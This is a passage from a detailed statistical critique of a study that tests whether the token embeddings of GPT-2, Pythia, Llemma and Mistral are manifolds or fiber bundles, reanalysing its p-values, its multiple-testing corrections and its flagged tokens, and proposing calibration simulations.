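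If the points cover this surface evenly, the number within a small distance r of the tip grows like r⁵, because the area up to height r is about 2πr⁵/5. The slope at the tip is therefore 5, although the surface is two-dimensional. That slope is constant at small radii, so the tip's curve has no bend there. The curves for points a little way along the thorn do bend, because the surface around them looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional at distances greater than the thorn's width. The count then grows faster again as the ball reaches the wider part. The tests can therefore detect a cusp from the points near it.

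The end of a line should be easier to find than the edge of a surface. For a point at distance δ from the end of a line, the number of neighbours is proportional to 2r up to r = δ and to r + δ afterwards, so the log-log slope drops at once from 1 to 0.5. At the same distance from the edge of a flat surface, the slope falls gradually from 2 to a minimum of 1.64. Comparing adjacent windows detects a sudden halving much better than a gradual fall of 18 per cent.

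The lollipop poses a different problem at points on the stick very close to the sweet. There, the slope rises among the nearest neighbours, which the range from v_min to v_max leaves out. That range includes only the part where the slope settles from its peak, so the tests could reject the manifold hypothesis at these points without rejecting the fiber bundle hypothesis.

The junction itself can be even harder to detect. In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Curry and Speranzon (2026) sampled positions in a square room with a winding corridor attached and plotted the neighbour counts around three points. In the middle of the room, the slope was 2. In the corridor, it was 1 up to a radius of about 0.3, then increased as the ball began to include part of the room. At the singular point, where the corridor meets the room, the slope was close to 2, and they note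 that estimates of local dimension can miss such points. A ball around the junction contains half a disc of room and a short piece of corridor. The count from the half-disc grows with the square of the radius and the count from the corridor only in proportion to it, so the room soon dominates the total.

A test may therefore reject at a neighbour of a singular point but not at the singular point itself. Other methods can do better on simple shapes. Curry and Speranzon ran a singularity detector called HADES on the room and on an hourglass, and it located the boundaries and singular points of both very accurately. But HADES scales poorly to data with many dimensions, while counting neighbours and fitting lines scales well. Curry and Speranzon suggest using the smoothed derivative of the neighbour curve to group points with similar surroundings, but describe the resulting estimates of singular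 points as coarse.

### How noisy the slopes are

A t-test works well when the values in each window are independent and extreme values are rare. We can check whether three-point slopes meet these conditions in the simplest case, where tokens are scattered uniformly at random through a flat space of dimension d. The gaps between log rᵢ and log rᵢ₊₁ are then independent, and each follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(di). Values near zero are the most likely under this distribution, so neighbours at nearly equal distances are common.

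This causes a problem if the program divides by the gaps, as the formula above does. Curry and colleagues, who adapted the method, fit log count as a function of log radius. For three points, this fit gives 75 to 100 per cent of the formula's slope, so it has the same problem. The formula's slope is approximately 2d/G, where G is the sum of two independent exponential variables, each with mean 1. When G is near zero, the slope is very large. In a perfectly regular space of 53 dimensions, about one slope in eleven would be below 27 and about one in sixteen would be above 265. The average would be 106, twice the true dimension.

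These slopes have infinite variance. The chance that a slope exceeds k times the dimension is about 2/k² for large k, so doubling k cuts the chance to a quarter and quadruples the squared deviation. Each doubling therefore adds about the same amount to the variance, and the total grows without limit. Using the change in log radius per unit of log count instead would avoid the problem, because it divides by the gap in log count, which is fixed.

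An infinite variance does not necessarily cause false rejections. If one slope in a window is far larger than the others, it raises the window's average and the standard error by about the same amount. The t-statistic is then close to 1 however large the outlier is, which gives a p-value of about 0.33 with ten slopes per window. Near-ties therefore tend to hide real changes in slope.

### Shared data between slopes

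The second problem makes false rejections more likely. The slope at the 100th neighbour uses neighbours 99 to 101, and the next slope uses neighbours 100 to 102, so the two share a gap. A window of 20 slopes is not 20 independent measurements. If the slopes had a finite variance and half of it came from each gap, consecutive slopes would have a correlation of one half, and the average of a long window would vary about 1.4 times as much as the t-test assumes. A nominal p-value of 0.001 would then be about 0.02, and a nominal 0.00005 would be about 0.004. The smallest p-values would be too small by the largest factor.

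The two problems have opposite effects, and their balance depends on the length of the windows. Running the tests on points scattered evenly over a flat sheet would show which effect is larger. The answer would carry over to higher dimensions because the slopes and their scatter are both proportional to d, so d cancels out of the t-statistic. For tokens spread evenly through a flat neighbourhood, the tests should therefore behave in 53 dimensions much as they do on a sphere. Real embeddings may not be evenly spread, and results on a sphere don't show what happens then.

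Multiplying the gap after the i-th neighbour by i would remove both problems. The resulting values are independent and all follow the same exponential distribution, with mean 1/d. The ratio of their averages in two adjacent windows then follows an F-distribution that does not depend on d. This makes the p-value exact for evenly scattered tokens, even in short windows.

For this exact test to give a p-value below 0.001, the estimated slope must change by a factor of almost 3 with 20 gaps in each window, or about 1.6 with 100 gaps. Correcting for multiple comparisons would raise these thresholds. For a token with a slope of 53, a change by a factor of 1.6 means a rise to about 85 or a fall to about 33, which is far more than one flat edge can cause. If a flagged token has a much smaller change than this, either its neighbours are spaced more regularly than random points would be, or the t-test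 has underestimated the noise.

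## What did the tests report for GPT-2, Pythia, Llemma and Mistral?

Robinson and colleagues rejected the manifold hypothesis at 195 of the about 164,500 tokens in the four models. They also rejected the fiber bundle hypothesis at 23 of those 195, and 19 of those 23 are in GPT-2. The table gives the number of rejections, with the smallest p-value in brackets.

| Model | Manifold | Fiber bundle, small radius | Fiber bundle, large radius |
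|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 (3 × 10⁻⁸) | 12 (9 × 10⁻⁶) | 7 (3 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Llemma 7B | 33 (5 × 10⁻⁹) | 0 | 1 (3 × 10⁻⁴) |
| Mistral 7B | 40 (3 × 10⁻⁷) | 1 (8 × 10⁻⁴) | 2 (8 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 54 (2 × 10⁻⁷) | 0 | 0 |

In GPT-2, the manifold test rejected at 68 of the 50,257 tokens, although the paper's abstract describes rejections as frequent. The share of flagged tokens ranged from 0.10 per cent in Llemma to 0.14 per cent in GPT-2. These rates are close to the 0.1 per cent significance level, so their interpretation depends heavily on how many rejections chance alone would produce.

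The tests found much weaker evidence against a fiber bundle than against a manifold. At the other 172 flagged tokens, the slope presumably decreases as the radius grows, which a fiber bundle allows. All 54 of Pythia's rejections are among these.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the token embeddings of three of the four models cannot be fiber bundles with large reach. For Llemma, the conclusion depends on one token, "pax" (p ≈ 0.0003), and for Mistral on three. Only three tokens have fiber bundle p-values below 0.0001: "Xan" and "laughable" in GPT-2 and "monitor" in Mistral. The other 20 significant p-values lie between 0.0001 and the threshold of 0.001.

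### Which tokens the tests flagged

These are the four flagged tokens with the lowest p-values in each model.

| Model | Token and p-value for the manifold test |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | "Xan" 2.8 × 10⁻⁸; "chemist" 6.0 × 10⁻⁸; "fry" 5.6 × 10⁻⁶; "laughable" 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llemma 7B | "clojure" 4.3 × 10⁻⁹; "agu" 8.5 × 10⁻⁷; a Cyrillic token 9.4 × 10⁻⁷; "custom" 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mistral 7B | "CV" 2.4 × 10⁻⁷; "ember" 2.0 × 10⁻⁶; a Korean character 2.2 × 10⁻⁶; "ĭ" 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
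| Pythia 6.9B | "psychotic" 1.6 × 10⁻⁷; a backslash with brackets 1.5 × 10⁻⁶; "1990" 2.3 × 10⁻⁶; "tiene" 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The p-values rise quickly after the first one or two tokens. In GPT-2 the p-value of "fry" is 94 times that of "chemist", and in Llemma the p-value of "agu" is almost 200 times that of "clojure". Only 18 of the 195 tokens have p-values below 0.00001.

GPT-2's list of flagged tokens has names ("Disney", "Vladimir", "Isaiah"), ordinary words ("juvenile", "reckless", "playground") and pieces of words ("otally", "uddled"). Several of the flagged tokens for Llemma, a mathematics model, come from programming, including the language name "Clojure", the text-search command "grep", and "endl", which ends a line in C++. Others are ordinary words in Spanish, German and French, such as "porque", "spielte" and "jeu". Mistral's list includes four Chinese characters and a control character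 that does not print. Pythia's includes the numbers 1990, 198 and 120.

GPT-2's list has "laughable" twice, with p-values of 0.0000081 and 0.0000156, and "Thankfully" twice, with p-values of 0.0000339 and 0.000278. Because the p-values differ, the repeated entries must be different tokens, probably with and without a leading space. The printed lists leave out spaces but mark some tokens "must start a word", which appears to mean that the token begins with a space. However, both copies of "laughable" have this mark and neither copy of "Thankfully" does, so at least two entries are marked incorrectly or are missing some other character.

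### How well the summaries fit the lists

Robinson and colleagues write that fiber bundle rejections are more frequent at large radii than at small ones, which they see as consistent with the idea that singularities reflect words with several meanings. But their table has 13 rejections at small radii and 10 at large. Llemma and Mistral each have one more rejection at large radii than at small, while GPT-2, which has most of the rejections, has 12 at small radii and 7 at large. A difference of three in 23 is well within chance, so the counts don't support a pattern in either direction.

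They also write that GPT-2's flagged tokens can only appear at the beginning of words. But 23 of the 68 tokens lack the mark, including "otally", "uddled" and "rodu", which look like the ends or middles of words such as "totally", "huddled" and "product".

Even a correct count of word-starting tokens would mean little without the share of such tokens in the whole vocabulary, which the paper's tables do not give. That share is probably large, because nearly every word in running text follows a space, so byte pair encoding tends to learn words with the space attached. The last column below gives the range of whole-vocabulary shares that would not differ significantly, at the 5 per cent level, from the share among the flagged tokens.

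| Model | Flagged tokens marked "must start a word" | Share | Compatible shares in the whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 45 of 68 | 66% | 54–76% |
| Llemma 7B | 23 of 33 | 70% | 53–83% |
| Mistral 7B | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31–60% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 of 54 | 59% | 46–71% |

If 60 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary began with a space, for example, a random draw of 68 tokens would contain about 41 such tokens, give or take four, so the observed 45 would be unremarkable. Counting the tokens that begin with a space in each vocabulary file would take a few minutes and show whether the observed counts are unusual.

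Robinson and colleagues summarize the Pythia results less accurately. At least 28 of the 54 flagged tokens are complete words or names, including "Hebrew", "reasonable", "Austria", "chairman" and "radiological", although the paper describes nearly all of them as word fragments or short sequences that mean little on their own. About 13 are clearly fragments, such as "carboh" and "ridic", and most of the rest are numbers, symbols or characters from other scripts.

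The summary for Llemma and Mistral is that flagged tokens either must start a word or are word fragments. Most tokens in a vocabulary fit that description, so it would be roughly true of a random sample too. It also does not cover the Chinese characters flagged for Mistral or the token "grep" flagged for Llemma.

Each model has tens of thousands of tokens and at most 68 flagged ones, so nearly all the tokens that begin words are unflagged. The pattern among the flagged tokens therefore doesn't support the converse claim in Robinson and colleagues' discussion, that tokens which begin a word or are fragments "are often located at an irregularity".

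### Local dimension across the vocabulary

The slopes also give two estimates of local dimension for each token, one from small radii and one from large. Robinson and colleagues report the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of each estimate across tokens.

| Model | Small radii: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Large radii: lower quartile, median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
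| Llemma 7B | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 | 8, 11, 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

The paper describes these figures as covering all tokens, while the poster by Robinson and colleagues describes them as covering only tokens for which the manifold hypothesis was not rejected. The difference hardly matters because the hypothesis was rejected for only about one token in a thousand.

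In all four models, the median dimension is much lower at large radii than at small ones. A fiber bundle with many small-scale dimensions and few large-scale ones would show this pattern. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025), by Robinson, Dey and Taisa Kushner, reports that two distinct dimensions are typical in a model with 32,016 tokens and 4,096 coordinates. They interpret the curve around one token as evidence of a negatively curved space (one where balls grow faster with radius than in flat space) in which every point is replaced by a high-dimensional sphere of a fixed size.

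At small radii, all three of Llemma's quartiles equal the number of coordinates, so at least three quarters of the tokens have an estimate of exactly 4,096. Noisy estimates would not agree so exactly, so the program most likely replaces any larger slope with 4,096. At a slope that steep, the number of neighbours grows a hundredfold while the radius grows by about 0.1 per cent. The nearest neighbours of a typical Llemma token must therefore all be at almost the same distance from it.

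Steep slopes of this kind do not require many dimensions in the underlying shape. Suppose the tokens lie on a 14-dimensional shape, and that each one is then moved a fixed distance in a direction of its own, at right angles to the shape and to every other token's move. No two tokens can now be closer than some minimum distance m, and the slope at radius r is

14 r² / (r² − m²).

The formula gives about 150 at r = 1.05m, 81 at r = 1.1m and 19 at r = 2m. A space with GPT-2's 768 coordinates can't contain 50,257 directions at exact right angles to each other, but random directions are nearly at right angles, so the formula roughly describes what random noise would do. A median of 389 at small radii therefore need not mean that GPT-2's tokens vary in 389 independent directions.

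The same example weakens an argument that Robinson and colleagues use for all four models. They conclude that none of the token embeddings is globally a manifold because the estimated local dimension varies so much from token to token. A connected manifold has a single dimension, but in this example the estimates can vary even though the dimension is 14 everywhere. This is because a token in a crowded region has its hundredth neighbour at a smaller radius, where the slope is higher. The variation would be better evidence if it remained after correcting for crowding.

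The estimates vary with the kind of token. GPT-2's distribution has at least three peaks. The poster describes the first group of tokens as numerals, months, days of the week and compass directions, the second as single English words, and the third as mostly word fragments. In Llemma and Pythia, but not in Mistral, tokens with unusually low fiber dimension often contain spaces or non-printing characters. Robinson and colleagues suggest that these models are therefore quite sensitive to the layout of text. That is a reasonable guess to test, but a low dimension in the embedding matrix doesn't show how strongly the model responds to a token.

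### The neighbourhood of "ember"

Mistral's token "ember", the letters that end "member" and "November", has the second lowest p-value in that model. Robinson and colleagues plotted its neighbourhood in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. They coloured each token by its p-value and labelled "ember" and "P" as apparent cusps, and ":" and "ly" as apparent pinch points. Many of the surrounding tokens are word endings such as "ive", "ise" and "ical". The poster labels one group as adverbial suffixes and another as infixes, which are pieces that go inside words.

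Of the four labelled tokens, only "ember" is on Mistral's list of rejections. The only evidence for cusps and pinch points at "P", ":" and "ly" is how the plot looks.

A plot of this kind is a projection, and a projection of a smooth object can have sharp points. For example, the curve (t, t², t³) is smooth, but dropping its first coordinate gives (t², t³), which has a cusp at the origin. A ribbon with a half twist, seen from the front, appears to narrow to a point where it is edge-on to the viewer and then widen again. A projection can also hide a sharp point. A cone seen from directly above its tip looks like a disc.

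A three-dimensional plot can show only part of the variation in such a neighbourhood. Mistral's median dimension at small radii is 48. If the points around "ember" varied equally in 48 directions, any three of them would contain one sixteenth of the variance, and distances on the plot would typically be a quarter of the real ones. Principal component analysis picks the three directions with the most variance, so the real share is higher, but the plot's fine detail could still be misleading. Robinson and colleagues also provide a video and views from other angles, but these show the same three dimensions and omit the other 4,093.

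The test result for "ember" doesn't depend on the plot, because it uses distances in all 4,096 coordinates. It supports a change in slope near the token, but not specifically a cusp. At the tip of the idealised cusp described earlier, the slope is constant at small radii, so if "ember" were such a tip, its low p-value would have to come from larger radii, where the ball reaches the rest of the cloud. The tests cannot identify the type of singularity, as Robinson and colleagues say, so the plot is better used to suggest shapes than to confirm them.

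### Llemma and Mistral

Llemma and Mistral offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. According to Robinson and colleagues, the two models have the same 32,016 tokens. If so, any difference between their embeddings comes from training, not the choice of tokens.

The two lists of flagged tokens have no readable token in common. The only possible match is a Cyrillic token, which both lists print as a placeholder. Robinson and colleagues see the differences between models as a sign that each model's training leaves an "indelible fingerprint" on its embeddings. The lack of overlap counts against their suggestion that singularities may also come from the language itself. If a word's meaning or grammar made its token irregular, the same tokens should tend to be irregular in both models.

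But two lists picked at random would probably not overlap either. With 33 tokens on one list and 40 on the other, the expected number of shared tokens is 33 × 40 / 32,016, or about 0.04. The lack of overlap could therefore reflect differences in training or just chance. Running the tests on two copies of one model, trained on the same data from different random starting points, would help distinguish these explanations, because tokens flagged in both copies would be hard to attribute to chance.

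Robinson and colleagues describe the differences in irregular tokens between models as highly statistically significant, but the counts for Llemma and Mistral do not support that. If both models had the same underlying rejection rate, totals as far apart as 33 and 40 would occur about four times in ten. The share of flagged tokens that must start a word differs more, at 70 per cent against 45, but a gap that size would still arise by chance about one time in twenty. The clearest difference is in local dimension, where the median at small radii is 4,096 for Llemma and 48 for Mistral. Whatever its cause, this is a real difference in how the tokens are spaced, and it concerns the whole vocabulary more than the flagged tokens.

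Robinson and colleagues infer from the flagged tokens that the two models should respond very differently to the same prompt, even before considering the differences in their later layers. They add that users probably cannot move a prompt containing tokens near irregularities from one model to the other without significant changes, and that this could cause problems for systems in which several models exchange messages.

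These results don't show that irregular tokens are a reason why language models trained on different data usually answer differently. Robinson and colleagues did not run any prompts through the models for this comparison. A model's later layers also learn to use whatever embeddings it has, so in principle two models could space their tokens quite differently and still give the same answers if their later layers compensated.

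The inference would also apply to few tokens, since the two lists together have 73 entries, or 0.23 per cent of the vocabulary. A prompt of 100 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary would have about a 20 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. Real prompts use some tokens far more than others, and a few of the flagged ones, such as Llemma's "though" and "kind", are common English words. A direct test could take prompts that work well in Llemma, replace "though" with "although" in half of them, and check whether the unchanged half loses more accuracy when both halves are moved to Mistral.

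## How many rejections would chance alone produce?

A valid test with a significance level of 0.001 wrongly rejects a true hypothesis about once in a thousand tries. The four vocabularies total 164,543 tokens, so about 165 false rejections would occur even if every token were regular. Robinson and colleagues report 195 rejections. The comparison is fair only if their p-values are not already corrected for vocabulary size, which is unclear from the paper. The pattern of the p-values suggests that they are probably uncorrected, in which case seven tokens stand out clearly from chance.

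### Why one token is enough for a proof but not for a test

One singular point is enough to show that a space is not a manifold. Robinson and colleagues can therefore draw a conclusion about GPT-2's whole vocabulary from 68 rejections.

A rejection is weaker evidence than a sighting of a black swan, however, because some rejections are false. If 50,257 people each flip a fair coin ten times, about 49 of them will get ten heads. Someone who heard only from those 49 might conclude that their coins were biased. Similarly, testing all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 at the 0.001 level would produce about 50 rejections on average, even if the null hypothesis were true for every token.

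| Model | Expected false rejections | Reported rejections | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50 | 68 | 1% |
| Llemma 7B | 32 | 33 | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 40 | 10% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50 | 54 | 32% |
| All four | 165 | 195 | 1% |

The last column assumes that the tests are independent, but the expected counts do not. Tokens that lie close together share many neighbours, so false rejections would tend to come in groups, and the totals would vary more than they would under independence. Only GPT-2's total looks high on its own, and shared neighbours could make even that total less surprising.

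### Two kinds of correction

If the correction for multiple testing covers the whole vocabulary, the program has in effect multiplied each raw p-value by the number of tokens. GPT-2's weakest rejection, "youngster" at 0.000987, would have a raw p-value of about 0.00000002. The chance of any false rejection in a model would be at most 0.001, so almost all 195 rejections would be real, and it would be a coincidence that the total is close to 165.

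If the correction covers only the comparisons between windows at a single token, each token still has up to a 0.001 chance of a false rejection. The table's expected counts then apply, and most of the 195 could be due to chance.

The program probably made some correction for multiple comparisons. Without one, up to 1,000 GPT-2 tokens would have at least one p-value below 0.001 by chance, since each token has 20 comparisons. The comparisons overlap, which lowers that number, but probably not to 68.

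### What the list of p-values suggests

One way to tell the two corrections apart is to look at the sizes of the p-values. If a hypothesis is true and the test is exact, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Nine tenths of the false rejections at the 0.001 level should therefore have p-values between 0.0001 and 0.001.

| p-value | Expected by chance | Reported |
|---|---|---|
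| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 148 | 147 |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Below 0.000001 | 0.2 | 7 |

The number of p-values in the top row is almost exactly what chance alone would produce, though the match is partly luck. The row has 81 p-values below 0.0005, where 66 would be expected, and 66 above it, where 82 would be expected. The lower rows contain 48 p-values, about 32 more than expected. The rejections look like a large group of accidental ones mixed with a few dozen that need another explanation.

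The rejection rates also do not differ significantly across models (chi-squared test, p ≈ 0.48), even though the median local dimension at small radii is 48 in Mistral and 4,096 in Llemma. If the rejections came from real features of each model's embeddings, the rates could easily have differed tenfold between models this different. A fixed false rejection rate would flag the same share of tokens in every model.

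If the listed p-values were already corrected for the whole vocabulary, the raw p-values would also have to be extremely small. For Llemma's "clojure", the listed 4.34 × 10⁻⁹ would correspond to a raw p-value of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. To produce that value, the average slopes would have to differ by about 20 standard errors with ten slopes in each window, or about 8 with a hundred. Such large gaps seem unlikely because the three-point slopes are so noisy.

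The evidence for a vocabulary-wide correction is weaker. The wording allows it, and the published paper's synthetic test on points sampled from a sphere gave p-values near 1. Uncorrected p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this result suggests that the program made some correction. But a correction at each token would also push many values to 1. With 20 independent comparisons, about 36 per cent of regular points would have a corrected p-value of exactly 1, and about 60 per cent would be above 0.5. Overlap between the comparisons would raise both percentages. The sphere test would favour the vocabulary-wide correction only if the sample was large and almost every value was 1.

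Together, the tables suggest that the correction is applied separately at each token. The code, which is linked from the poster by Robinson and colleagues, would show whether the correction step receives the p-values of one token or of the whole vocabulary.

### Why most of the flagged slopes fall

Chance alone does not fully explain the 195 rejections. For tokens scattered evenly through flat space, the slope is as likely to rise as to fall from one window to the next, so about half of all false rejections should be increases, or about 82 of the expected 165. The tables list only 23 increases, which are the fiber bundle rejections.

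One possible reason is that the slope falls with distance around most tokens, flagged or not, as the median dimensions suggest. Because the slopes are so noisy, the test might miss this decline at most tokens and reject only at the few where noise exaggerates it. The manifold hypothesis would then fail at most tokens, and the flagged ones would differ from the rest mainly by luck, so the list would be weak evidence of which words are unusual.

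The two words that appear twice in GPT-2's list, "laughable" and "Thankfully", are evidence in the other direction. Each pair could be one token listed twice, once for each range of neighbour counts, which would also explain why only one entry of each pair appears among the fiber bundle rejections. This is simpler than reading each pair as two forms of one word, with and without a leading space, and the printed marks don't fit that reading.

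Chance would rarely produce such pairs. If every GPT-2 token had a partner and the flagged tokens were a random selection, the expected number of flagged pairs would be about 0.05. If each pair were instead a single token flagged independently in two ranges, the expected number would be about 0.02. Two pairs are therefore evidence of something unusual around these words. It could still be something small, such as one tight cluster of neighbours at nearly equal distances, which could raise the slope in one window and lower it in the next.

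If the tables count some tokens twice, GPT-2 has 66 flagged tokens, and each range may have had its own 0.001 chance of a false rejection. The expected number of false rejections across the four models could then be as high as 329, well above the 195 rejections reported. That would mean either that the t-test rejects less often than its nominal level implies or that its correction covers both ranges together.

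### What survives a stricter correction

If the listed p-values are corrected only at each token, a reader can apply the vocabulary-wide correction by hand. Dividing an error rate of 0.05 by the number of tokens gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.000000995 for GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.00000156 for Llemma and Mistral. Seven tokens pass:

- "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2
- "clojure", "agu" and one Cyrillic token in Llemma
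- "CV" in Mistral
- "psychotic" in Pythia

The Llemma token "custom" has a p-value of 0.00000163, just above the threshold for rejection. The Holm-Bonferroni procedure selects the same seven tokens, because its threshold barely changes after a few rejections among tens of thousands of tests.

A looser standard is the false discovery rate, the average share of rejections that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it by comparing the k-th smallest p-value with k times the Bonferroni threshold. It then rejects the null hypothesis for the largest p-value that passes and for every smaller one.

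| Rule | GPT-2 | Llemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 68 | 33 | 40 | 54 | 195 |
| False discovery rate of 0.05 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Holm-Bonferroni at 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Holm-Bonferroni at 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last rule uses the significance level that Robinson and colleagues chose for single tokens, and only "clojure" passes. "Xan" misses narrowly, with a p-value of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ against a threshold of 2.0 × 10⁻⁸.

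The claim that the embeddings do not form a manifold with large reach holds at the 0.05 level, because one real irregularity is enough to contradict such a manifold and each model has at least one token that passes the vocabulary-wide correction. The claim that each model has a few dozen irregular tokens is not supported. A paper could have claimed only that such tokens exist by reporting each model's minimum p-value with that correction.

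The correction weakens the fiber bundle claim more, because "Xan" is the only one of the seven tokens where the test also rejects the fiber bundle hypothesis. In Llemma, the test rejects that hypothesis only at "pax", with a p-value of 0.000243. Chance alone would give Llemma about eight p-values that low, about four of them for increases in slope. In Mistral, the strongest fiber bundle rejection is at "monitor", with a p-value of 0.0000767, and the probability of at least one increase that significant by chance is about 70 per cent. After the correction, the evidence against a fiber bundle comes from one token in one model, whereas Robinson and colleagues claimed such evidence in three models.

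### Whether a p-value of one in 36 million is accurate

The rejections for these seven tokens depend on the extreme tail of the t-test, where small departures from the test's assumptions matter most. The p-value of "Xan" means that a regular token would give a result this strong about once in 36 million tries, a rate far too low to check with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If sharing data between slopes made the averages vary 1.4 times as much as the t-test assumes, the true p-value for "Xan" would be about 0.00009, and about four GPT-2 tokens would have a result that strong by chance.

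The counts rule out an error of that size at every token, because it would also flag about 1,000 GPT-2 tokens at the 0.001 level. A smaller uniform error does not fit either. To produce seven p-values below 0.000001, the test would have to understate the scatter by about 20 per cent, which would give nearly 1,000 tokens across the four models p-values below 0.001. The excess of tiny p-values must come either from real irregularities or from a minority of tokens where the test is much less accurate, and the tables cannot show which.

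### The choice of neighbour range

Robinson and colleagues chose the range from v_min to v_max after inspecting the curves of neighbour count against radius for a sample of tokens. Some inspection is reasonable because the reach is unknown, but they used the same vocabulary to choose the range and to compute the p-values. If the sampled curves visibly bend at certain counts, a range that includes those counts will give more rejections than one chosen without looking at the curves.

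The choice of range could matter even if no curve had a real bend. With about 50 false rejections expected in GPT-2, the count would typically vary by about 7 from range to range. Someone who tried ten separate ranges and kept the one with the most rejections would report about 61 on average. That would explain much of the difference between 50 and 68, but none of the very small p-values. It could also happen in good faith, because a range that shows clear corners looks like the right range.

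Rerunning the tests with several ranges would show how much the choice of range matters. A real irregularity at a given distance should produce a rejection in every range that comfortably includes it. If the rejections are due to chance, rerunning the tests on a range with no neighbours in common with the original would reject only about one in a thousand of the originally rejected tokens again, which for GPT-2 is practically none. Setting the range on Llemma and then using it unchanged on Mistral would also help, since the two models have the same tokens.

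### What outside work adds

No independent replication of the counts appears to have been published. *Literature Review*, a blog review of the paper, calls it intuitive that words with several meanings would disturb a smooth shape. That is a reason to test the idea, but it isn't evidence about whether "Xan" or "chemist" passed by chance. Neither is an obvious example of a word with several meanings.

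Tools for checking such methods have progressed further. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) describes a controlled testbed for comparing geometric estimators with known answers. The testbed's own estimates come close to the true values in conditions where general-purpose estimators are unreliable or hard to use. One of the paper's example studies examines how the theoretical bounds of Fefferman and colleagues scale. The tests for token embeddings need to be checked in the same way, on samples as large and as high-dimensional as a real vocabulary.

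### A simulation that would calibrate the tests

The sphere shows that the program can return high p-values on a simple smooth shape, but not how many of 50,257 tokens it would flag in a smooth cloud with GPT-2's dimensions and spacing. A researcher could find out by running the program on such clouds, which contain no singular points, and counting the rejections.

The simplest simulation needs no embeddings or distance matrix. For tokens scattered evenly in flat space, a computer can draw the gaps between successive log distances directly from their exponential distributions, and one such simulation covers every dimension. A billion simulated tokens would be enough to check the p-value of 0.00000003 for "Xan", because about 30 of them should fall below it. If 3,000 did, the p-value would be 100 times too small. With a hundred neighbours per token, the simulation would take a hundred billion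 random numbers, which a graphics card can generate in well under a day.

A second simulation should copy the uneven shape of a real vocabulary. For GPT-2, the researcher could:

1. Sample 50,257 points from a 14-dimensional sphere, matching the median dimension at large radii.
2. Place the sphere in 768 dimensions and move each point a fixed distance in a random direction of its own, which produces steep slopes at small radii.
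3. Adjust the size of the moves until the median dimension at small radii is near 389.
4. Run the published program with the same neighbour range and significance level, and record the number of rejections, their p-values and the share that are increases in slope.
5. Repeat with 20 or more independent clouds.

Around nearly every point in such a cloud, the slope falls with distance, as it does around GPT-2's tokens, but the cloud has no junctions, cusps or pinch points. If typical runs flagged about 68 points, with increases at about one in four, GPT-2's list could be explained without any unusual tokens. If all 20 runs flagged fewer than 68, the chance of a count as high as GPT-2's under the simulated null hypothesis would be about one in 21. Matching the 0.001 level would take 999 runs.

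At the original 12 hours per model, 20 clouds would take ten days on the same desktop processor and probably a few hours on a graphics card. Llemma needs its own version of the simulation. An earlier edition of the paper gives Llemma's median dimension at small radii as more than a million, so a typical token's nearest neighbours are at almost identical distances, and rounding errors in the embeddings could affect the slopes.

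The same setup can measure how often the tests detect real singularities. The researcher would add a few hundred points where a thin strand meets the sphere, then count how many points the program flags at the junctions, near them and elsewhere. Without the detection rate, the researcher can't tell whether a vocabulary with 68 rejections has almost no singular tokens or thousands that the tests miss.

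## What besides a singular token could cause a rejection?

A few of the rejections, such as "Xan" in GPT-2 and "clojure" in Llemma, are hard to explain by chance. But a rejection shows only that the number of neighbours grew at different rates in two adjacent windows. A singularity can cause that, but so can sharp bending, uneven spacing, or a group of tokens at nearly the same distance. Uneven spacing is the strongest alternative explanation, because a study of GPT-2 found it on a large scale.

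### Bending and near-contact

Robinson and colleagues accept that a smooth manifold can fail the test by bending more sharply than their minimum reach allows. Bending within that limit also changes the slope, but gradually. On a 14-dimensional sphere, the slope is 14 for tiny balls, 13.3 when the ball's radius is half the sphere's, and 10.7 when the ball's radius equals the sphere's, which is also the sphere's reach. On a 53-dimensional sphere, the slope falls to about 37 at its reach. But the tests cover only a narrow band of radii, so even near that reach the slope falls by only about a tenth between the 10th and the 1,000th neighbour.

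Near-contact has even less effect in many dimensions. Suppose a flat sheet folds back on itself so that a second layer runs parallel to the first. If the sheet is two-dimensional, the slope jumps from 2 to 4 when the ball around a token reaches the second layer. If it is 14-dimensional, the slope never rises above 14.6, because the second layer can at most double the count and does so slowly.

A large change in slope therefore needs a more extreme shape, such as the thin closed tube that replaced the lollipop's stick earlier. That surface is a manifold with a very small reach, and at distances greater than the tube's width it gives the same curve as the lollipop. In such a case, "high curvature" and "singularity" describe the same arrangement of tokens.

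The more practical difficulty is that nobody knows the reach. Robinson and colleagues judged it by eye, and they cite several papers on why it is hard to estimate, including *Estimating the reach of a manifold via its convexity defect function* (Berenfeld and colleagues, 2022) and *Nonasymptotic rates for manifold, tangent space and curvature estimation* (Aamari and Levrard, 2019).

The reach is a minimum over the whole shape, so a single place where the shape bends sharply or comes close to itself can determine it. If one in a thousand tokens is near such a place, a random sample of 100 tokens will include none of them about nine times in ten, and the estimated reach will then be too high.

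Noise has the opposite effect. If two points are 0.1 apart on a flat sheet and an error lifts one of them by 0.01, the quotient in Federer's formula is 2 × 0.01 / 0.1², or 2. This implies a reach of 0.5, although the sheet's true reach is infinite.

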